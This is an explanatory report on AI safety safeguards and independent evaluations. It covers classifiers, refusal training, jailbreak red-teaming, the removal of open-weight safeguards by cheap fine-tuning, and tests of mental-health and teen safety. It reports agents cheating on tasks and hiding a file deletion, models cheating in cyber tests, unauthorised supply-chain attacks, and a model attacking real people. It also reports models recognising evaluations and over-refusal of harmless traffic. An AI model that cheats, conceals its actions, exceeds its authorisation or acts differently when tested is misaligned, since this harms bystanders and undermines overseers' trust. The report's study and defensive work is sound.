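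A technique can also be published before it is ready for use. The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a consumer product. Many releases also add no new safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had largely the same safeguards as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

### Training data, preferences and principles

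Developers can use a keyword list or a classifier to remove unwanted pages from a model's training data before training begins. OpenAI reduced the sexual content in GPT-4's training data and later filtered material on weapons out of GPT-4o's. In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists changes to the composition of the training data among its alignment improvements.

The best public experiment on filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without material useful for biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about that subject and equally well on unrelated tests. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, so a search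 tool can undo much of the benefit. Filtering also suits specialised facts better than behaviour such as flattering users, because no particular set of pages teaches a model to flatter.

Training on human preferences changes a model's behavior directly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example replies and ranked several replies to the same prompt. The researchers trained one model to predict the rankings, then trained InstructGPT to write replies that this model would score highly. People preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. When answers had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

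InstructGPT's safety gains were mixed. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but more when the prompt asked for toxic text. The contractors had put helpfulness first during training, and the model had learned to do as people asked. The training also lowered scores on some standard language tests. This kind of training can also make a model sycophantic.

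Anthropic addressed the first problem by training models on written principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model criticise its own replies against a principle, such as avoiding harm, and rewrite them. They trained it on the rewritten replies. A model then judged which of two replies fitted a principle better, and those judgements replaced human rankings for harmlessness. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human rankings alone, at a similar level of helpfulness, and it explained its objections more often than it evaded the question. With too much of this training, the model began to add stock phrases of reassurance to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

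### Reasoning about rules, and safe completions

In 2024, OpenAI began teaching its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, the text of its safety policies and training them to work out how a policy applies to a request. With this method, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, the models don't have to infer the rules from examples alone. In its launch post for o1-preview, OpenAI reported that the model replied safely to 93.4% of difficult harmful prompts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. It also answered 97.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 91.0% for GPT-4o.

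That result is unusual because most safeguards reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. But o1-preview was also more capable in general, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the safety training from that of better reasoning. The approach also requires more computing and time for each reply, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

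*ALTSTEER* (2026) reviews recent work which found that safety training centred on refusal is often shallow and brittle. If someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, a model that can only comply or refuse risks either turning away a worried parent or helping someone who wants to hurt others. A safe completion would name the products to keep apart, explain what to do after an accident, and leave out anything that would help a person produce a gas on purpose.

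OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training reward that penalises unsafe replies in proportion to their severity and credits both direct help and indirect help, such as a safer alternative. In controlled experiments, models trained this way were much more helpful. They also gave safer replies to requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and their remaining mistakes were less serious. GPT-5 showed the same improvements over o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but the two differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

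A patient user might still get harmful help by combining pieces from several conversations, even if a grader would pass each piece on its own. For Astra, OpenAI worked on letting its safeguards take account of more than one conversation.

### Moderation filters

ChatGPT launched with a filter around the model, a classifier that scores text for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. OpenAI had released the filter to outside programmers in August 2022 and described it in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). In the ChatGPT launch post, OpenAI warned that it expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and block some safe content.

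OpenAI filters both the inputs and outputs of ChatGPT Images 2.0. It blocks a request if any text or picture in it violates OpenAI's policy, and it checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This second check catches unacceptable images that result from innocent descriptions.

An ordinary classifier learns a fixed policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy requires new examples and more training. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner instead takes the written policy as input and reasons about whether the content breaks it. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI can therefore update its rules faster, and that it often launches new models with stricter policies and more computing power for this check. Running such a model on every message would take a lot of computing power. A common solution is to check everything with a small, fast classifier and pass only suspicious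 cases to the larger model.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published more detailed evidence on its constitutional classifiers than exists for any other safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works only once would be of little use.

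Anthropic staff first write a constitution, here a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes large numbers of requests and replies of both kinds, and software translates, rewords and disguises them to add variety. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the reply for forbidden content as it is written and cuts it off if the score gets too high. To cover a new danger, staff can change the list and generate new examples.

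Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by a classifier, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many were answered. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks. None of their 113 reports produced answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. The exercise also exposed an ordinary software bug that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

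The first version's main drawback was its 44% refusal rate. For a second version, the researchers added many more kinds of harmless content to the constitution, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model. In tests with automated attacks, including methods absent from its training, this version blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though they rose more for harmless questions about chemistry. Compute use rose by 23.7%. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

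*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses that attackers had learned to exploit. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request through harmless text. Others got the model to reply in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the reply. Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. This offers limited protection, since the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

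To fix this, the researchers built a classifier that evaluates each reply together with its prompt. It was harder to evade but took 50% more compute to run, so they put a check that needs little compute in front of it. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, which uses numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Averaging over several words keeps a single alarming term from triggering it. If the probability is high, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination works well because the two tend to make different mistakes.

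In the table, a serious weakness means that an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks of prompt and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
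| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design saves a lot of computation, and the evidence for this is convincing. Assuming the earlier design still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the final one would add less than 1%. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent only about 5.5% of requests to the second stage.

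The other two improvements, in refusal rate and resistance to attack, are less clear. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. But when they rebuilt the earlier design with a stricter limit on false alarms, it refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Testers found one weakness in 198,000 attempts, which is a very small count. At the earlier design's rate, they would have expected to find between three and four, and would still have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

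No tester got the final system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. No paid tester had managed this with the two-classifier system either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. So even when paid testers find no universal jailbreak, one may still exist.

Both papers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, whereas a reply about fasting or loneliness may suit one user and harm another. A classifier that reads a single exchange can't easily tell those users apart, so a similar system for harmful advice would probably make many more mistakes.

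### How many harmless requests a classifier blocks

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that a classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is a real attempt to get help with a chemical weapon, and that a classifier catches 95% of these attempts. Out of a million requests, 100 would be harmful and the classifier would block 95 of them. The second version of Anthropic's classifiers added refusals for 0.38% of conversations. At that rate, the classifier would refuse 3,800 of the million requests, and 3,705 of those would be harmless, or about 39 for each harmful request blocked.

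The next table repeats the calculation for two base rates. It assumes that every system catches 95% of harmful requests, a rate Anthropic measured only for the second version.

| System | Share of traffic refused | Harmless requests blocked per harmful one, if 1 in 10,000 is harmful | If 1 in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 44% | About 4,600 | About 46,000 |
| Second version | 0.38% | 39 | About 400 |
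| Probe and classifier | 0.05% | 4 | About 52 |

When harmful requests become ten times rarer, the number of mistaken blocks for each harmful request stopped rises roughly tenfold. Ordinary users notice no difference, because the second version refuses about one request in 260 either way. A company therefore has to weigh the harm it prevents against the harm each mistaken block does. For chemical weapons, inconveniencing 39 chemists seems acceptable if it stops one attempt. For suicide, a mistaken block can do more harm, because a person in distress who gets an error message may give up on finding help. This is a good reason to respond to signs of distress with a more careful reply instead of a block.

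### A classifier for images of child abuse

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Companies find such images mainly in two ways. They compare each upload with digital fingerprints of known material, and they use classifiers to estimate how likely an unfamiliar image is to show abuse. Fingerprints can't catch new images, which have become a larger part of the problem because people can now generate them with AI. OpenAI already used fingerprints and a classifier from the child-protection group Thorn.

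According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. This would roughly halve the number of images human reviewers look at for each abusive one they find, which matters because the work can damage their mental health.

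Results from early partners varied. At the image company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's most confident flags. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things, but some variation would be normal even with identical methods, because the proportion of abusive material differs between platforms. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) reports that the model card explains why precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be very different on real traffic than on a test set. On a platform with little abusive material, a larger share of the same classifier's flags will be false alarms.

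Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that, according to the card, the classifier caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged "Black", compared with 84.5–90.3% for other racial groups. It therefore missed abuse in images tagged "Black" 2.5 to 4 times as often as in the other groups. An average over all children would have hidden this difference. The 2018 proposal for model cards, whose first author, Margaret Mitchell, also co-wrote the 2026 essay, centered on this problem with averages.

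The card also reports weaker results for images of the youngest children and notes that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, says this is the first model card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST connected OpenAI's classifier to its own review tool, and someone who works there co-wrote the essay, so its praise isn't fully independent. Its main point still seems right. Other suppliers publish no comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers miss more or fewer of these children. Outsiders can't easily test those classifiers, because possessing the test images is a crime in most countries.

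### When a safeguard gets worse

Safeguards trained into a model can weaken from one release to the next, but Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran old jailbreaks against Astra to check that they no longer worked.

GPT-6.2 followed eleven weeks later. In his review of its system card, Mowshowitz lists OpenAI's own highlights, including that the company adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. Moving a refusal boundary means training or instructing a model to decline more of the requests near the line. This is a quick repair, but it also leads the model to refuse more people with legitimate reasons to ask. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for its plain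 disclosure but judges that the change solved only part of the problem.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how other safeguards can hide a regression in a model's refusals. One version it tested lacked the biological classifiers that normally surround the model. That version rarely refused requests for help in getting around biological screening, whereas earlier models without the classifiers had refused more often. Versions with all the safeguards of the finished product refused throughout the testing. SecureBio told OpenAI about the gap on 30 October, and the updated versions it received on 6 November refused every request on the test.

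OpenAI fixed the fault in the model eleven days before the public release. A customer would never have noticed it, because the classifiers compensated for it. This is the main argument for using several layers of protection, and also a reason to test each one separately. If OpenAI had tested only the complete product, it could have released a model whose safety depended entirely on the classifiers, and one successful attack on them would have been enough to get past its protections.

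### Routing, age prediction and parental controls

In September 2025, OpenAI began to route some sensitive conversations in ChatGPT to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. When a classifier detects signs such as acute distress, ChatGPT switches models for the next reply. OpenAI said its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. The switch makes replies slower and gives users less control, and some users complained that ChatGPT had switched models without telling them.

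The benefit of routing depends on how often the classifier recognises conversations that need care and how much safer the second model's replies are. If the classifier recognises 80% of these conversations and the second model gives half as many unsafe replies as the first, routing would prevent 40% of unsafe replies. No published experiment measures these two rates for ChatGPT. The choice of the second model also needs regular checks, because a newer model may do worse on self-harm than the one it replaces, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's tests.

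Age prediction also uses a classifier, but it assesses the user instead of the conversation. OpenAI introduced it in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system uses the person's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when they are active and how they use the product. If it estimates that someone is under 18, ChatGPT applies the stricter rules for teenagers, which an adult can lift by proving their age. OpenAI's launch announcement gave no error rates. The share of restricted users who are adults also depends on how many users are under 18. If one user in ten is under 18 and the system is right 90% of the time for both teenagers and adults, half of the people it restricts will be adults, and one teenager in ten will still get the adult version.

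Since 29 September 2025, ChatGPT's parental controls have let parents link their account to their teenager's, set hours when the chatbot is unavailable, turn off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The main limit is that the teenager has to agree to the link and can end it, although the parent is then notified. The controls also don't help a child whose parents don't know about the account. They probably help families who use them, but OpenAI's announcement described advice from experts and didn't mention any trial of whether the controls reduce harm.

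### Identity checks and account suspension

Some safeguards depend on who is asking. The simplest is a limited release, such as the GPT-5.6 preview. A more flexible approach lets users prove their identity to get help with sensitive work that the model would normally decline. Wrong refusals then hinder a hospital's security team less, since the team needs the same knowledge as an attacker. Identity checks do not protect against an approved person who misuses the access, or against someone who steals their password.

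OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make the model's refusal boundary stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The same question can then get a full answer on one account and a refusal on another. Users whom OpenAI flags by mistake will get many more refusals and may not know why.

The last step is to suspend a user's access. In November 2026, OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT that interrupt attempts to find child abuse material and direct the user to help. OpenAI also deletes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities, according to Newsroom America.

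The best evidence for such warnings comes from outside AI. When Pornhub showed British users a warning and a link to a helpline after searches for child abuse material, researchers at the University of Tasmania found that about four in five sessions with a warning contained no further search of that kind. The trial had no randomly chosen comparison group, and some people may have gone to other websites. A determined person can also evade a suspension by opening a new account, but suspensions make it harder to try many jailbreaks one after another, which is how testers usually find one that works.

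### Open-weight models

Most of the safeguards above run on the developer's servers, but anyone who downloads a model's parameters can run the model without those servers. The developer can't make the new operator use moderation filters, classifiers, routing, age prediction, parental controls or identity checks, and it has no account to suspend. It also can't fix a weakness in copies that people already have. A company that runs an open-weight model in its own app can still apply all of these measures.

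A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but they are easy to remove. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot on a single graphics processor for less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two tests and kept its general abilities.

Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains a model to withstand simulated attempts to remove its safeguards. The method withstood many of the attacks its designers tried, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to the attack could defeat it. In some cases, changing the random order of the training examples was enough.

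Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, because an attacker has to teach the model something it never learned. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. This is the strongest result so far for open-weight models, but the models tested were fairly small, and someone with the right documents could still supply them in the prompt.

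Developers can also offer safeguards for others to use. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks content against a policy the operator supplies. It gives responsible businesses a good, free filter but doesn't constrain malicious users, who can leave it out. In its technical report, OpenAI recommends using the model only to classify content, not to chat with the public. OpenAI tested the model's safety in chat anyway because it couldn't prevent that use.

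Developers can also test before release how dangerous a model could become without its safeguards. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI retrained the company's gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then it did worse than o3, another OpenAI model, which was below the company's High threshold for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published gpt-oss's parameters partly because of this result. Such a test can justify a release only while the model is too weak to do severe harm. It also doesn't cover better retraining methods or tools developed later, which attackers could apply to the same copies years after release.

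## Independent safety tests and shared standards

Most of the scores described so far come from companies that tested their own models. Outside testers use different test cases and define failure differently, and in 2026 some of their results looked much worse than the developers' own. But each group uses its own method, so a parent or hospital has few common measures for comparing two chatbots.

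### Transluce's mental health evaluation

On 31 August 2026, Transluce published an independent test of how models respond to people in a mental health crisis. The researchers simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants, which eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. A language model played each of 157 users, many designed as difficult edge cases. The conversations averaged about 20 messages, and automated judges scored each one for 14 behaviours.

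More than 30 clinical experts, some of them from the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define the 14 behaviours. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The rest are less clear-cut, such as helping with a story about suicide when details suggest the user is writing about themselves.

Newer models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users find human support more often. Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping to write farewell notes to relatives.

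Every model faced the same simulated users, and so many of these users were hard cases that the comparison between models is more informative than the rates themselves. Even among the newer models, the difference between 2% and 36% is large enough to matter to someone choosing a chatbot.

A simulation like this can give wrong results if the simulated users don't write like real people or the judges misread the replies. Transluce checked for both problems with human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic on real conversations. The companies' data also helped the researchers make the simulated users more realistic, which would have been hard for outsiders to do alone. Transluce then published the transcripts, judgements, user profiles and scoring rules, so anyone who distrusts the judges can score the conversations again. Developers can also train on the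 published cases, as they can with MentalHealthBench.

Conversations of 20 messages are still too short to show whether someone becomes dependent on a chatbot over several months.

### The app and the developer interface

Most outside testers reach a model through its API, the interface that programmers use to build products. The public mostly uses an app, to which the company adds instructions, memory and filters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the app than through the API, apart from the app's banners that point users to crisis services. This weakens the common defence that a model scored poorly because the test left out protections in the finished product.

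Transluce could test GPT-4o and the other older models only through the API, because their developers had already removed them from the apps. People who used those models in 2024 or 2025 may have received different replies, so the 69–82% range does not directly measure what they experienced.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), another independent audit, found that models behaved very differently in the chat app than through the API, and concluded that API tests aren't enough. This is compatible with Transluce's result, since an app can behave differently without being consistently safer. In the app, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, but even updated models still showed substantial amounts of both behaviors.

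The audit also found that the same API endpoint gave opposite results when tested two months apart. A safety score can therefore go out of date while the product's name stays the same. Averages can also mislead, because conversations with nearly the same average score developed very differently from turn to turn. A model that begins badly and recovers is less worrying than one that gets steadily worse.

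### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features, instructions and classifiers that it turns on for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, had just finished testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts. It reran the same prompts after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

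Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
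| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in these tests, and clinical reviewers judged much of its advice sound. The rating came largely from missed referrals. On three of the five severe harms, ChatGPT scored below the 95% that Common Sense Media requires. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score on OpenAI's self-harm test for teenagers is consistent with this, because Common Sense Media also counts replies that leave out necessary help as failures.

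The before-and-after comparison is weaker than the overall finding. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, as Common Sense Media acknowledges. The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts, and the researchers didn't calculate how often their raters agreed. The fall in hotline referrals on depression prompts, from 63% to 3%, is too large to dismiss as noise, but it could have come from a change to the model or from the new teen settings.

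The testers also tried to trigger the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. They discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour each, but received no alerts. After reviewing a draft, OpenAI said that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time, so only the results from those linked for longer count as failures of the alerts.

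ChatGPT's age prediction did no better. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote about middle school, puberty and summer camp. ChatGPT never switched these accounts to the teen version, even after a user said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. But the test used too few accounts to establish an error rate.

### Cheating by agents

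The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, with reports on 78 models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

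| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's three models score from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how its models will behave. Small differences near the top of the table mean less, because with 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others would score 4%.

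Unlike Transluce, Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, but this means outsiders can't check whether the scenarios are fair. The company also tests jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons. Single attempts on chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them against Astra would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

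*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that every model examined in the institute's cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models did not consistently do so more often. The institute counts as cheating any step that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task, such as searching the internet for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. When the institute asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

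Cheating also makes capability scores unreliable, because a model may pass a hard test without having the skill the test measures. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand to prevent this, but testers may not have time to do so before a release. UK AISI adds that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Government tests before release

UK AISI also tests some models before public release. Its work on GPT-6 Astra shows why outside tests are useful. In OpenAI's own test, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, but UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by compromising software or services that the target relies on.

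The two tests used different scenarios, and UK AISI switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity. Still, together the results show that a model that scores zero on one test can still have the problem. The institute published its result on 28 September, 25 days after the first customers got access, so those customers had only OpenAI's more reassuring figure when they started.

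The institute also measures the most dangerous things models can do. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately planted any weaknesses. Both Astra models solved it. The testers had again disabled the safeguards, so the result measures the models' ability and doesn't show what a ChatGPT user could get them to do.

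Developers can decline to submit models for testing. Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic released without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The institute did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. The pause overlapped with the release of Mythos 5.1, but the overlap alone doesn't show why Anthropic skipped the testing.

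### AILuminate

These tests can't easily be combined, because a 4% cheating rate and a 74% referral rate have no common scale. The best-known attempt at a shared scale is AILuminate, which MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, launched on 4 December 2024. It covers twelve hazards:

- Physical hazards: violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
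- Other hazards to people and their rights: nonviolent crime, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property.
- Hazards that depend on context: sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal guidance.

MLCommons tested the first group of models with more than 24,000 prompts, and a set of evaluator models judged whether each reply broke the rules. It then graded each system mainly by comparison with a reference built from freely available models. A system gets "Very Good" if it breaks the rules less than half as often as the reference, "Good" at 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate, "Fair" at 1.5 to 3 times and "Poor" above that. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, which requires that fewer than 0.1% of replies break the rules.

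If the reference model breaks the rules on 2% of prompts, a model that breaks them on 0.9% is graded "Very Good". One that breaks them on 2.8% is still graded "Good", although it fails more often than the reference. Relative grades are easy to understand and can become stricter as better reference models appear. However, they don't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable, since a whole industry could do badly on a hazard and still get good grades.

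In AILuminate's first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated "Very Good" and GPT-4o "Good". No system was rated "Excellent". Despite its grade, GPT-4o later did poorly on self-harm in OpenAI's harder test and often reinforced delusions in Transluce's simulations. The main reason for the difference is probably that AILuminate used single prompts, while the other tests included whole conversations. AILuminate also has no category for delusions, sycophancy or emotional reliance.

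*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared test for suicide risk that, unlike AILuminate, uses conversations. One model plays a user with a set level of risk, and another scores the chatbot's replies against a guide written by clinicians. Most of the researchers work for Spring Health, which sells mental health care, so wider adoption would be more convincing if an independent body ran the test.

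### Standards for companies and evaluators

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving its procedures. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets these requirements, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The standard sets no maximum rate of harmful replies, so a certified company that follows its own procedures can still release a model that performs badly on self-harm tests.

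AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, applies to evaluators and covers the independence of their evaluations, the access they had and how openly they report their work. Transluce published a disclosure based on AEF-1 with its mental health evaluation, along with a template of the agreements it had signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant evaluators access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer can use these terms to influence when a test takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published. Disclosing the terms helps readers judge whether a favourable result might have been the only kind the evaluator could publish. However, AEF-1 doesn't specify what score a safe model should get.

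Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. They place the best current practice at the first level, where auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. The second requires more confidential information and covers the whole company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The researchers also want a body to accredit and oversee the auditors, as there is for financial auditors.

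### Which harms had a common pass mark

The next table lists independent tests and shared standards that a developer could have cited. The "Public since" column gives the earliest well-established date. A grade counts as a pass mark only in the loose sense that buyers can ask for it.

| Harm | Shared test | Public since | Common mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe single replies about suicide or self-harm | AILuminate | December 2024 | Relative grade |
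| Poor handling of suicide risk in a conversation | VERA-MH | May 2026 or earlier | None agreed |
| Unsafe specialised advice | AILuminate | December 2024 | Relative grade |
| Help with weapons, in single replies | AILuminate | December 2024 | Relative grade |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | Transluce's evaluation | August 2026 | None agreed |
| Emotional reliance or manipulation of the user | None widely adopted | Not applicable | None agreed |

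When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it had no suitable common grade to cite for any of these harms. MLCommons had published a trial version of its benchmark the month before, with suicide and self-harm among its seven hazards, but warned against using it to assess the safety of real systems. From December 2024, a developer could cite a grade for single replies about self-harm. Open tests such as OpenAI's MentalHealthBench now cover the longer conversations that worry clinicians most, but the industry has not agreed on a minimum score. The companies' thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks are not a shared standard either, because each company defines its own.

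A company could set and publish its own minimum standard without a shared one. A shared standard mainly helps outsiders tell whether the company's minimum was unusually low.

### Evaluation awareness

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. But a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

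Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring whether a model acts on its suspicion that it is being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of the test seemed to shape what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in the model's behaviour.

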